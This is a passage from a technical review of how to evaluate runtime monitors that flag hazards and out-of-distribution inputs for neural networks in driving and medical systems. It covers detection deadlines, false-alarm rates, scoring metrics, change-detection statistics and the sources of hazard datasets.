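That defence holds for the figure of 0.9998, which testers can check on whole approaches to a sign, though they would need thousands of them. The per-image rate is still not a safe substitute. If the network either hits or misses on all 12 images of a sign together, one that just meets the 0.9 requirement misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the allowance. A network can fail the target with much less dependence between images than this. Suppose it misses every image of 1% of signs, perhaps those with the sun low behind them, and hits on 91% of the images of the rest. Its per-image rate is 90.1%, which passes, but it misses at least one sign in a hundred, 50 times the allowance. Nor is a rate of 0.9 necessary to meet the target. A network that hit on exactly six images of every sign would have a rate of 50% and never miss a sign.

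### When does the episode begin?

Unlike a runway sign, which is either in view or not, fog thickens gradually, so evaluators have to choose a measurable quantity, such as visibility, and a value at which the episode begins. The starting value need not affect the result. Suppose visibility falls by one metre every second, and a flag is useful only until visibility reaches 70 metres, because soon afterwards the car can no longer stop within the distance it can see. If the episode begins at a visibility of 100 metres, T is 30 seconds, and if it begins at 150 metres, T is 80 seconds. A flag at 90 metres has a delay of 10 seconds in the first case and 60 seconds in the second, but it comes 20 seconds before the deadline in both.

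A problem arises if evaluators move the start of an episode without changing T. With a start at 150 metres and a T of 30 seconds, the same flag is half a minute late. A hazard corpus should therefore record both a start and a deadline for each episode.

Some hazards are visible early, such as a broken-down lorry on a straight road, which may come into view 300 metres away. At 25 m/s the car then has a T of 9.4 seconds, or 94 images instead of 14, and even a slow monitor will usually detect the lorry in time. If most of the episodes in a corpus come from straight, open roads, the coverage figure will be high, but it is unlikely to hold on bends or behind the crests of hills.

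Evaluators could start the episode only when the lorry is 100 metres away, which brings T back to 1.4 seconds. But a strict scoring rule would then treat any flag in the preceding 8 seconds as a false alarm, however useful, because it came before the episode began.

### Alarms that come before the hazard

Some monitors are designed to raise the alarm early. Kaakai and Raffi propose combining monitors on three timescales. The first checks whether the model's current inputs and outputs are within bounds. The second looks for patterns in recent readings, such as an oscillation, and the third extrapolates the trend to predict whether the output is about to leave its bounds. The second monitor uses up part of T because it has to wait for several readings, while the third can gain time. Kaakai and Raffi report results only for the first monitor, which checked photographs of welds from a car plant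 for blur and bad lighting, so their work does not show how reliable the third one's predictions are.

*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) tests early alarms in simulation. An artificial pancreas reads a diabetic patient's blood glucose every few minutes and sets the rate of an insulin pump. The researchers injected faults into the control software of two such systems. They used 20 virtual patients and ran 8,820 simulations on each system, each covering about 12 hours in five-minute steps. Their monitor checks every insulin command against rules whose thresholds are fitted to each patient. One rule forbids cutting insulin while glucose is high and rising and too little earlier insulin is still active. Faults led to a hazard in 34% of the runs on one system and 39% on the other. The paper calls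 this share "hazard coverage", but it measures how often a fault becomes dangerous, not how well the monitor detects hazards.

Glucose drifts into danger much as fog thickens, so they needed a rule for the start of a hazard. They scored each reading G, in milligrams per decilitre, with an established risk function:

risk = 10 × (1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381))²

The risk is zero at a reading of about 112 and rises in both directions. It is just under 8 at both 70 and 180, the limits of the normal range, and about 22 at 50. Zhou and colleagues averaged the risk over a window such as an hour, separately for low and high readings. They labelled the window hazardous if the average passed 5 on the low side or 9 on the high side and kept rising. The thresholds are still a choice, as with the collision score for cars, but anyone who applies them to the same data will get the same start time for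 the hazard.

Zhou and colleagues then measured two intervals. Time-to-hazard runs from the fault to the hazard and corresponds to the FTTI. Reaction time, as they define it, runs from the alarm to the hazard, which is the time left to act. If the alarm comes one hour after the fault and the hazard two hours after the alarm, time-to-hazard is three hours, reaction time is two and the detection delay is one. Time-to-hazard averaged about three hours on one of the two systems, but this average is a poor deadline because the hazard arrives sooner in many runs. In 7.1% of the hazardous runs, it arrived even before the fault, because the controller had caused it without one. They don't establish how late a correction can start and still work, which T would require, and say only that time-to-hazard is an upper limit.

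To score early alarms, they used a tolerance window. An alarm is correct if a hazard follows within the window, and a hazard is missed if no alarm came in the window before it. The length of the window matters a great deal. A device that raises alarms at random, once an hour on average, would "predict" 86% of hazards with a two-hour window and 15% with a ten-minute one. The same idea carries over to detection coverage if evaluators accept flags from up to a time δ before the episode begins:

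C(T) = P(−δ ≤ delay ≤ T | episode)

Here the delay runs from the start of the episode to the first flag inside the window, so it is negative if that flag comes before the episode starts. A delay measured this way should be reported with both δ and T. In the lorry case, a δ of 8 seconds would credit the monitor with every flag raised since the lorry came into view.

The study's results also suggest that false alarms come in clusters. One of the comparison monitors, a decision tree trained on the same data, raised false alarms on 8% of single readings on one system. If these were independent, practically every run of 150 readings would contain at least one, but only 56% of the runs without a hazard did. The rule-based monitor had a rate of about 1% per reading, which under independence would put a false alarm in more than half of the runs, but only 12% had one. The comparison is rough because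 the rates per reading also include runs with hazards, but the gaps are large.

The monitor with the longest warning did not prevent the most hazards. Zhou and colleagues repeated the simulations and let four of the monitors trigger the same automatic correction. The rule-based monitor gave about two hours' warning on average, prevented 54% of the hazards and caused 8 new ones through needless corrections. The decision tree gave a longer average warning but prevented 40% of the hazards and caused 227 new ones. A third monitor, which used a model of the patient's metabolism to predict the next glucose reading, warned at least 1.6 hours later than the rule-based one and prevented only 4%.

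The rule-based monitor raised an alarm in about 99% of the hazardous runs, so missed detections explain little of the 46% that it failed to prevent. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the pump, which was the only means of correction. A pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. If a fault causes an overdose, the monitor has to raise the alarm before the pump has delivered much of it, which may be long before the glucose readings look dangerous.

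## What do the usual detection scores leave out, and what do false alarms cost?

Published tests of monitors rarely give C(T). Most report three scores computed on single images: AUROC, AUPR and FPR95. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) reviewed how researchers evaluate OOD detectors and found that every work they reviewed included AUROC.

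### What the three scores average

In a typical test, the monitor scores every image and flags those that score above a threshold. OOD images should score higher than ordinary ones. The true positive rate is the share of OOD images it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary images it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves across its whole range. It equals the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ordinary one. It is also the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, weighted equally, although a car could use only a tiny part of that range. Suppose one monitor flags half of all OOD images with no false positives but cannot tell the other half from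 ordinary images. Its AUROC is 0.75. Another monitor catches no OOD images until it also flags 10% of the ordinary ones, then catches every OOD image. Its AUROC is 0.90, but it is useless at any false positive rate below 10%.

AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. Precision depends on the share of OOD images in the test. A monitor that flags 95% of OOD images and 5% of ordinary ones has a precision of 95% if half of the images are OOD, and 0.2% if one in 10,000 is.

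FPR95 is the share of ordinary images that a monitor flags at the single threshold where it catches 95% of the OOD images. But Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that papers differ on which images count as positive. If ordinary images are the positives, FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the monitor misses when it accepts 95% of the ordinary ones. For one simulated detector in their paper, the two versions are 46% and 80%.

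A perfect AUROC means only that some threshold separates ordinary inputs from OOD ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated two detectors with an AUROC of 100%. One left a wide gap between the scores of ordinary and OOD images, so almost any threshold would work, while the other left hardly any gap, so a slightly misplaced threshold would cause many errors. The researchers propose a metric that averages the rates of misses and false positives over all thresholds, so lower is better. It is 5% for the first detector and 43% for the second. The metric gives misses and false positives equal weight, and they advise reporting it alongside the error rates at one fixed threshold.

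### Time, severity and the number of alarms

None of these scores depends on the order of the images. Shuffling a recording's images would not change AUROC, even though C(T) depends entirely on when the first flag comes.

The scores also count every OOD image equally, whether or not it affects what the system should do. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) makes a similar criticism of statistical tests for changed conditions. In its example, a planner has drawn police districts to balance demand. If demand grows evenly across the city, a test will detect the change even though the best boundary stays the same.

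The scores also don't show how many alarms a driver would get. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 108,000 an hour, so a monitor with a 5% false positive rate would flag 5,400 ordinary images an hour. The number of alarms depends on how these flags cluster. If they come in bursts of 90 images, the driver gets 60 alarms an hour, each three seconds long. Waiting for three consecutive flags before raising an alarm would remove isolated flags but none of these bursts. Testers therefore have to measure the false alarm rate on continuous recordings.

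Many monitors with good scores would raise false alarms on more than 5% of ordinary images. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) tested three monitors on four networks, with CIFAR10 as the ordinary images. When the out-of-distribution images were pictures of house numbers, the highest AUROC was 97.2%. The same combination of monitor and network had an FPR95 of 10.4%, which at 30 images a second is about 11,200 false alarms an hour.

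The results also depended heavily on what the unfamiliar images showed. With one network, the same monitor had an FPR95 of 0.5% for random noise and 42% for house numbers. With another network, its AUROC for noise was 5.5%, because it almost always rated the noise as more familiar than real photographs. Even versions of a network with nearly identical accuracy differed by up to 20 percentage points in AUROC.

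### Risk–coverage curves

Testers can also score the monitor and the model together. They plot the model's error rate on the inputs the monitor accepts (the risk) against the share of inputs it accepts (the coverage). This coverage is unrelated to C(T). A good monitor first rejects the inputs the model is most likely to get wrong, so the risk falls as coverage shrinks.

Henriksson and colleagues identify points on this curve that correspond to a requirement. The coverage breakpoint at performance level (CBPL) is the share of inputs that the monitor can accept while the model keeps the accuracy it had on ordinary test images. In tests with equal numbers of CIFAR10 images and unfamiliar photographs, the CBPL was mostly between 38% and 43.5%. To regain the original accuracy, the monitor thus had to reject 13% to 24% of the ordinary images along with the unfamiliar ones.

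CBPL penalises more accurate networks because they have a higher accuracy to regain. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, a network with 91.2% accuracy had a CBPL of 45.4%, while one with 94.6% accuracy had 41.8%. Henriksson and colleagues therefore added Cov10, the share of images the monitor can accept with an error rate of 10%, which sets the same requirement for every network. A third breakpoint is the share of images that remains once the monitor has caught every unfamiliar one. The earlier study left it out because the two sets of photographs shared some classes, so no monitor could be expected to separate them fully.

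*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to networks that label every pixel of a street scene. A monitor rejected pixels whose outputs were far from those seen in training. Risk was one minus the overlap between predicted and true regions (their intersection divided by their union). The paper's example safety requirement limited risk to 15% and required the monitor to accept at least half of the pixels.

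Three networks trained on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset met this requirement on new images from the same collection while accepting more than 98% of pixels. On American recordings, they could accept less than 1% of pixels at 15% risk. In recordings from outside Europe, even the best network could accept half of the pixels only if the allowed risk was raised to 28.6%. On some datasets, one network's risk rose as the monitor became stricter, because the monitor removed correct pixels before wrong ones. These results are also somewhat optimistic, because the range of thresholds was fitted to each image separately, which a car could not do while driving.

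Unlike AUROC, a risk–coverage curve shows the model's errors on the inputs the monitor accepts. But it still treats each image or pixel separately and leaves out the consequences of rejecting one.

### Safety gained and availability lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, include these consequences. They give each output of the model two values. The safety return, S, adds up how safe the situations that follow are, and the mission return, M, adds up how much of its task the system completes. They then compare the system with the monitor, without it, and with a hypothetical model that makes no errors:

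Safety Gain = average of (S with monitor − S without monitor)

Residual Hazard = average of (S with perfect model − S with monitor)

Availability Cost = average of (M without monitor − M with monitor)

The averages include all test inputs. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard the model creates without a monitor.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and a monitor flags 80 of these errors and 90 of the 900 correct answers. If each unflagged error reduces safety by one point and each needless flag reduces the mission score by one point, the Safety Gain is 0.08, the Residual Hazard is 0.02 and the Availability Cost is 0.09. With these values, the measures are the usual rates rescaled. Dividing the Safety Gain by the share of errors (0.1) gives the true positive rate, 80%, and dividing the Availability Cost by the share of correct answers (0.9) gives the false positive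 rate, 10%.

Now suppose that only 10 of the 100 errors are dangerous, say missed pedestrians, and the other 90 are misread parking signs. If the 20 errors the monitor fails to catch include all 10 dangerous ones, its Safety Gain drops to zero and its Residual Hazard is 0.01, although it still catches 80% of the errors.

In one of the paper's experiments, a monitor for CIFAR10 images had a Safety Gain of 0.074, a Residual Hazard of 0.251 and an Availability Cost of 0.154. By the same divisions, it flagged about 23% of both the errors and the correct answers, which is no better than flagging images at random.

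In a simulated driving experiment, a safety monitor's scores depended heavily on the choice of returns. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars and an emergency braking system should stop the car. They added disturbances such as smoke, sun glare and missing pixels, and the monitor stopped the car whenever it detected low contrast or an implausible change between images. When they scored the detector's errors image by image, the monitor did well, with a Safety Gain of 0.187, a Residual Hazard of 0.060 and an Availability Cost of 0.065. When they scored accidents and driving time instead, the figures were 0.075, 0.075 and 0.800, which means the monitor prevented only half of the accidents and removed 80% of the availability. A single false alarm ended a drive, so even a low false alarm rate per image could stop the car early in most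 runs.

False alarms can also make a system less safe. In another experiment, a drone had to find an emergency landing site, and the monitor rejected sites that looked dangerous. The monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.805 and a Residual Hazard of 0.195 when judged on whether it rejected bad sites, but 0.108 and 0.212 when judged on the safety of the site the drone finally chose. The second pair of scores is worse because rejecting a good site may leave only worse ones. If no site is left, the drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The needless insulin corrections in Zhou and colleagues' simulations did harm in a similar way.

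These three measures are averages, so they can hide a rare disaster. *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vasiliuk, 2025) proposes looking at the expected maximum risk in a limited number of samples. Suppose ordinary errors happen once in 1,000 images and do one unit of harm each, while missed OOD inputs happen once in a million images and do 1,000 units each. Each kind adds 0.001 units per image to the average. But the expected harm from the worst single event is about 1.6 units in a run of 1,000 images and about 630 units in a run of a million, which a camera at 30 images a second records in just over nine hours.

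By the same reasoning, OOD detection can be unnecessary if outliers are rare enough and the run is short. Vasiliuk finds that on popular image benchmarks, errors on familiar images often account for most of the risk.

### Coverage at a stated false alarm rate

C(T) accounts for time but not false alarms, so a monitor that flags every input gets a perfect score. Measuring delay alone also ignores false alarms. As *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) points out, without a limit on false alarms the best rule is to declare a detection in the first frame. Evaluators should therefore report C(T) at a stated false alarm rate, such as "95% within 1.4 seconds, at one false alarm an hour". To compare two monitors, they should set the thresholds so that both have the same false alarm rate.

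Even one false alarm an hour may be far too many. Suppose a car meets one hazard per 100 hours and its monitor has a coverage of 95%. In 100 hours it raises 0.95 true alarms on average and 100 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is true. With h hazards and F false alarms per hour,

share of alarms that are true = C(T) × h / (C(T) × h + F)

| False alarm rate | False alarms in 100 hours | Share of alarms that are true |
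|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 100 | 0.9% |
| One in 10 hours | 10 | 8.7% |
| One in 100 hours | 1 | 48.7% |
| One in 1,000 hours | 0.1 | 90.5% |

With one false alarm an hour, perfect coverage would raise the share only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while halving the false alarms would almost double it.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the car or driver reacts. If the car only slows a little, 100 false alarms may be a nuisance. If it brakes hard on a motorway, some of them may cause collisions. Suppose that every hazard in this example would end in a crash without the monitor, and that every timely flag prevents the crash. Even then, the monitor does more harm than good if more than about one in 105 false alarms causes an equally bad crash. If the alarm goes to a driver instead, and 99 of the last 100 alarms were false, the driver has little reason to react quickly to the next one.

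When a detector raises one false alarm per 100 hours, about half of its alarms are true. At 30 images a second, this false alarm rate allows at most one false alarm in 10.8 million images. A benchmark with 10,000 ordinary images is too small to measure a rate that low, and an FPR95 of 10% is about a million times higher.

### Accumulating evidence over time

A monitor can reduce false alarms by combining evidence from several images, but this delays detection. The statistical theory of this trade-off is called quickest change detection. According to the survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), it goes back to Shewhart and Page's work on industrial quality control. It assumes that observations follow one probability distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards, and the task is to detect the change soon without too many false alarms. The usual constraint is a minimum mean time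 to false alarm, the average wait for an alarm when nothing has changed. The false alarm rate is one divided by this time.

Page's method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence:

W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + log(p₁/p₀))

Here p₁ is the probability of the latest observation if the change has happened, and p₀ is its probability if it has not. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a long quiet period does not delay the response to a later change.

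Suppose a monitor flags 50% of images during a hazard and 5% of ordinary ones, each independently of the others. With logarithms to base 10, a flagged image adds 1 to the total because a flag is ten times as likely during a hazard. An unflagged image subtracts 0.28 because the lack of a flag is about half as likely during a hazard. On average, the total rises by 0.36 per image during a hazard and falls by 0.21 per image on an ordinary road until it reaches zero.

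If the threshold is b, the mean time to false alarm is at least 10^b images. For a camera that takes ten images a second, a threshold of 4.56 keeps false alarms to at most one an hour on average. At that threshold, a hazard takes about 13 images on average to trigger the alarm. If the car has 1.4 seconds, or 14 images, to detect the hazard, the coverage is 69%.

The earlier rule, which raises an alarm at the third hit within 14 images, has 99.4% coverage. But on an ordinary road, 3% of all 14-image stretches contain at least three hits, or about 77 an hour. Both rules use the same hits and misses, and their coverage differs (69% versus 99.4%) because they allow different numbers of false alarms.

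Raising the CUSUM threshold by 1 makes the guaranteed time between false alarms ten times longer and delays detection by only about 2.8 images. The main advantage of accumulating evidence is that the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. But when T is 1.4 seconds, an extra 0.28 seconds is a long delay. The calculation also assumes that the images are independent. If the monitor flags the same harmless shadow in 20 successive images, CUSUM counts 20 pieces of evidence instead of one.

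Classical methods minimise the mean delay, often for the worst possible moment of change, but a system with a deadline needs to limit how often detection comes too late. In the example, the mean delay is close to 13 images, but 31% of hazards are still undetected after 14. Less common methods maximise the probability of detecting the change by the deadline.

*Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (2014) shows that under this criterion, the best rule can be Shewhart's, which is simpler than CUSUM. Shewhart's rule uses only the latest observation and raises an alarm if that observation is sufficiently more likely after a change than before. This makes sense if the alarm has to come with the first observation after the change, because all earlier observations predate the change and contain no evidence of it.

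*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) extends the approach to a window of several observations, with a limit on the average time between false alarms. It also allows for several episodes, each with an unknown start and length. One of its measures is the probability of detecting a randomly encountered change within the window, given that the detector is still active when the change begins. With a window of 14 images, this probability is C(1.4 s) for a monitor that has not already stopped the car with a false alarm.

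The best rule for this measure needs only recent observations. It adds up the evidence for each possible starting point of the hazard within the latest window and compares the sum with a threshold that also depends on recent observations. Earlier evidence is irrelevant because a hazard that began before the window is already past its deadline.

The basic theory assumes that the distributions before and after the change are known. Developers can estimate the first from ordinary driving, but they can hardly know the second for a hazard that nobody has recorded. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) therefore presents a monitor that needs only the distribution before the change. The monitor checks a network that predicts where nearby vehicles will go. Once the vehicles have moved, it can calculate how far off each prediction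 was.

Guo and Su found that even in normal traffic, these errors switch between a low level on quiet roads and a higher one in dense traffic or during abrupt manoeuvres, so a monitor that reacted to every rise would raise many false alarms. Their monitor groups the errors into blocks of 50 and measures how much the pattern of successive errors in each block differs from the usual pattern. It then subtracts a fixed allowance from this difference and adds the rest to a running total, as CUSUM does. Shorter blocks gave noisier results, and longer ones delayed detection.

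They tested it by shifting recorded vehicle paths by half a metre on average, which more than doubled the prediction errors. On motorway data, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.93 and an FPR95 of 24%, both better than the five alternatives. They also compared delays at equal mean times to false alarm, and their monitor was 15% to 35% faster than the alternatives. This is the right kind of comparison, but their tables give the mean time to false alarm as "about 2" without a unit, so readers cannot work out how many false alarms an hour would accompany those delays. The method also uses up part of T before it starts, because a prediction for the next three seconds, for example, can be fully checked only three seconds later.

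### Choosing a threshold for an unknown threat

All of these methods need a threshold, which developers have to choose before they know what inputs the monitor will receive. Benchmarks often avoid this difficulty by using each set of OOD images to choose the threshold for that same set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that evaluators should use one threshold for all sets and choose it without using the test images.

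Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much it helps to know the threat in advance. They combined the three image collections and two network designs from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* with four monitoring methods to make 24 monitors. They tested how well each monitor caught the network's errors under nine threats, again a mix of new classes, altered images and attacks. They chose the thresholds in four ways: using ordinary images alone, ordinary images and examples of the threat to come, ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats, or all of these together.

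They first chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting monitor rejected every image in the final test. They then either balanced the numbers of errors and correct answers before computing F1, or used the g-mean, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of correct answers accepted.

Thresholds worked best when developers had both ordinary images and examples of the threat the network would face. Performance was significantly worse without those examples. Using the best measure for each approach, adding the eight other threats to the ordinary images gave no better F1 score than ordinary images alone and a worse g-mean. When the other threats were included, adding examples of the right one made no significant difference because there were too few of them among the rest. Dang and colleagues therefore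 recommend that developers who don't know the threat use only ordinary images and choose the threshold by g-mean. Ordinary images are enough for this because the network also makes errors on some of them.

They compared the approaches mainly by rank, so the results show which approach was better more clearly than how much better it was. Their measures also give errors and correct answers similar weight, which would not suit a car. They found that the usual threshold in the literature, which accepts 95% of correct answers, catches fewer errors than one chosen by g-mean. But at 30 images a second, even the usual threshold would flag thousands of correct answers an hour, so a car needs one that accepts a much larger share of them. Developers can set that threshold from long recordings of ordinary driving, because counting false alarms requires no hazards, but those recordings cannot show how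 much coverage is left.

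## Where do hazard corpora come from?

Developers need hazard episodes to measure coverage, but ordinary driving contains few of them. Developers can list hazards in an analysis, take them from crash videos, search fleet recordings, stage them, simulate them or damage normal images. Each source favours certain hazards, which biases the coverage figure.

### Hazard analysis

Engineers usually begin with a structured analysis that produces a list of hazards to look for or recreate. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team goes through the system function by function and applies guide words such as "no", "late" and "other than". If a car's function is to list the objects ahead, the team might consider cases where a mattress on the road is missing from the list ("no"), appears as a road marking ("other than"), or appears only when the car can no longer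 stop ("late").

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from how a system is controlled. Engineers diagram its controllers, sensors, actuators and human operators, look for control actions that would be unsafe in some situation, and work out what could cause them.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026) applies related methods to a car feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The hazard is that the perception software misclassifies the road and the feature switches on where the driver still needs to steer. The paper traces this hazard to possible root causes, including a flaw in what the network has learned, and recommends matching each cause to a class of test scenarios.

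Such a list reflects what the team thought of and what it was told to examine. Under ISO 26262, the hands-off feature fell into the lowest category, which carries no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible for the car. A second analysis under the SOTIF standard found that the same feature could lead to severe injuries. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that engineers often exclude components in the lowest category from further analysis, which would keep their hazards off the list. The list also doesn't show how often each hazard occurs.

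### Crash and fleet recordings

Some hazard corpora come from real dashcam footage. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) presents 1,500 clips of about 40 seconds from cameras that start recording when they sense hard braking or sudden acceleration. Annotators reviewed hundreds of thousands of videos, and the team sampled 400 collisions, 350 near-collisions and 750 clips of normal driving from them.

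Drivers don't trigger the camera if they see a ladder early and change lanes smoothly, or if they fail to notice it and pass it by luck. The dataset also includes only events that involved cars or trucks and a real or potential frontal impact, which excludes pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles, animals and stationary objects such as mattresses. Its hazards are therefore cars and trucks, the objects a driving network has probably seen most often.

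The normal clips are of limited use for counting false alarms. They total only 8.3 hours, and they come from the same trigger, so they contain far more hard braking than an average journey.

Moura and colleagues list 16 earlier collections of crash videos, from 222 clips to about 15,000, some of them synthetic. Online videos have a further bias, because someone had to film the accident and think it worth uploading. They can also disappear, as with one collection of 1,500 clips whose YouTube links no longer work.

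Developers can instead search ordinary fleet recordings for dangerous moments. In *iPrism*, Cui, Jha and colleagues (2024) did this with a risk score based on escape routes, the paths a car could take over the next few seconds without hitting anything. The score is the share of these routes that other road users block. In the Argoverse driving dataset, 90% of the scores for individual road users were 0.02 or lower, and only 1% were above 0.33. Cui and colleagues attribute the low scores to the human drivers, who avoid danger while collecting data. By looking for high scores, they found a pedestrian crossing in front of the car (0.72) and an oversized vehicle partly in its lane (0.69).

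This kind of search finds only hazards that its score can measure. The escape-route score, for example, leaves out weather and road conditions, so it would miss fog. If developers search with the same monitor they later test, they fill the corpus with hazards that monitor has already flagged.

The Challenge of Out-of-Label benchmark (COOOL) has nearly the opposite bias to Nexar's. In *COOOL* (2024), AlShami, Kalita and colleagues selected about 200 dashcam videos by hand for rare or novel hazards, such as kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke. According to *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the videos come from different parts of the world and vary in quality. They are a good source of unfamiliar objects, but hazards such as kangaroos are much more common in the collection than on most roads.

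### Staged, simulated and corrupted scenes

Researchers can also stage hazards by placing objects on a road and driving towards them, as in the Lost and Found dataset. They know what the object is and where it lies, and they can repeat the drive at several speeds. But they avoid anything that endangers the driver, so staged scenes tend to contain small obstacles and few fast-moving ones.

Simulation can supply examples of crashes without anyone getting hurt. Cui and colleagues simulated 1,000 versions of each of five crash types from a report by NHTSA, the US road safety agency. These types account for about 80% of US accidents. In them, a car cuts in from behind, a car cuts in from ahead, the car in front slows to a stop, two cars collide ahead, or a car hits the test car from behind. The team discarded 190 versions of the collision ahead because the two cars had not collided, which left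 4,810 scenarios.

The equal numbers of each type don't reflect how common the types are, which matters when evaluators combine the results. The team also varied speeds and distances uniformly, so extreme manoeuvres are as frequent as typical ones.

Whether a scenario counts as hazardous depends on which system is driving. One driving program crashed in 1,577 of the 4,810 scenarios. In 1,000 versions of a scenario where a car cuts in from ahead, this program crashed in 170 and a second program crashed in 671. A corpus that included only crashes would contain about four times as many of these cut-ins if it were built with the second program instead of the first.

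Cui and colleagues also measured how long their risk score had stayed above zero immediately before each crash. This lead time averaged 3.69 seconds, compared with 0.83 seconds for time-to-collision, a standard measure that divides the distance to a vehicle in the car's path by the closing speed. Time-to-collision gave no warning of either kind of cut-in, because the other car was not yet in the path. But when the car in front slowed down, time-to-collision gave 3.30 seconds of warning and the risk score gave 2.22, so a corpus with only slowing cars would have reversed the ranking.

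The comparison also sets no limit on false alarms. In the Argoverse recordings, the combined score for all road users was above zero about half the time, so an alarm triggered by any score above zero would sound for much of an ordinary journey.

Computers can also search for hazards. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, looks for combinations of traffic situations and network outputs that make a system unsafe. Testing each combination requires a computationally intensive simulation, and the tester cannot always control details such as a pedestrian's random path, so the same settings may be safe in one run and dangerous in the next. Sharifi's method searches for the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations, so it collects borderline cases. Coverage on those may differ a lot from coverage on typical hazards.

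The easiest way to build a hazard corpus is to add fog, blur or noise to normal data. The evaluator knows exactly when the disturbance begins and how strong it is, but can add only disturbances that someone has thought of. The test can also be too easy if fog appears at full strength from one image to the next, because a monitor may react to the sudden change, which real fog would not produce.

### What a corpus entry must contain

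A recording of a hazard becomes usable for C(T) only with some further information. Here is a complete entry for an invented episode:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recording | No. 417, front camera, 30 images a second, night, dry road |
| Hazard class | Debris in the lane (aluminium ladder) |
| Start time | 14.20 s, the first image in which the ladder is at least 10 pixels wide |
| Situation at the start | Speed 22 m/s, distance 90 m |
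| Required time, T | 1.76 s, for a car that brakes at 6 m/s² and starts 0.5 s after the flag |
| Severity | Severe injuries, survival probable |
| Origin | Staged on a closed track |
| Driver's reaction | Steers around the ladder from 16.90 s |
| Used in tuning | No, set aside before the developers chose a threshold |

If a monitor raises its first flag at 15.10 seconds, the delay is 0.90 seconds and the episode counts as covered. The entry also includes speed and distance so that evaluators can recalculate T for other vehicles.

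The driver's reaction changes the later images. If the driver had braked after half a second, the ladder would have approached more slowly, and the monitor would have had more images of it than in a car that relied on the flag. Here the driver waits until after the deadline at 15.96 seconds, so the images before then are realistic. In recordings from public roads, the driver will often have reacted earlier.

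Datasets need a rule for setting a hazard's start time because people disagree about when it starts. Moura and colleagues asked ten annotators to mark the earliest moment at which an attentive person could see the danger coming, and used the second-latest answer. If the median answer for a clip is 18.2 seconds and the second-latest is 18.9, a flag at 18.6 seconds comes 0.4 seconds after the median start but 0.3 seconds before the second-latest. Other crash datasets start the episode when the other vehicle first appears, which may be long before anything looks wrong.

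The Nexar test clips have no public labels for when the danger starts, so *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) assumes it starts 2.0 seconds before the accident in every clip. In the main dataset, the interval from the alert time to the event averages 1.6 seconds and ranges from a few frames to 4.5 seconds.

The last field shows whether the episode can still serve as a fair test. If developers adjust a threshold until the monitor detects the ladder, that episode is no longer evidence of how the monitor handles new debris. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) divided Nexar videos into 485 for development and 479 in reserve before computing its later results. Cui and colleagues separated training and test data less strictly. They trained a crash-prevention controller on one scenario of each type and tested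 it on all scenarios of that type, including the training one. Reusing one scenario in 1,000 hardly affects the result, but the other 999 are variations on it, so the test shows little about other kinds of hazard.

### How the existing corpora compare

| Corpus | Size | Origin | Labels | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexar, by Moura and colleagues | 1,500 clips, half with an event | Dashcams triggered by hard braking or acceleration | Type of event, weather, light, type of road | Alert time and event time |
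| COOOL, by AlShami and colleagues | About 200 videos | Dashcam videos selected by hand | Objects in every image, names of hazards | Whether the driver has reacted, for every image |
| NHTSA-based scenarios, by Cui and colleagues | 4,810 scenarios | Simulation | Type of crash, speeds and distances | Full simulated course of events |

None of the three corpora includes a required time. Evaluators could derive it most easily for the simulated scenarios, where they know every position and speed. With Nexar, they could subtract the time a car needs to react from the interval between alert and event. If the reaction takes one second, the average clip leaves 0.6 seconds for detection, and many clips leave none. With COOOL, they could start the episode at the first image that labels the hazardous object, but they would have to estimate speed and distance from the video.

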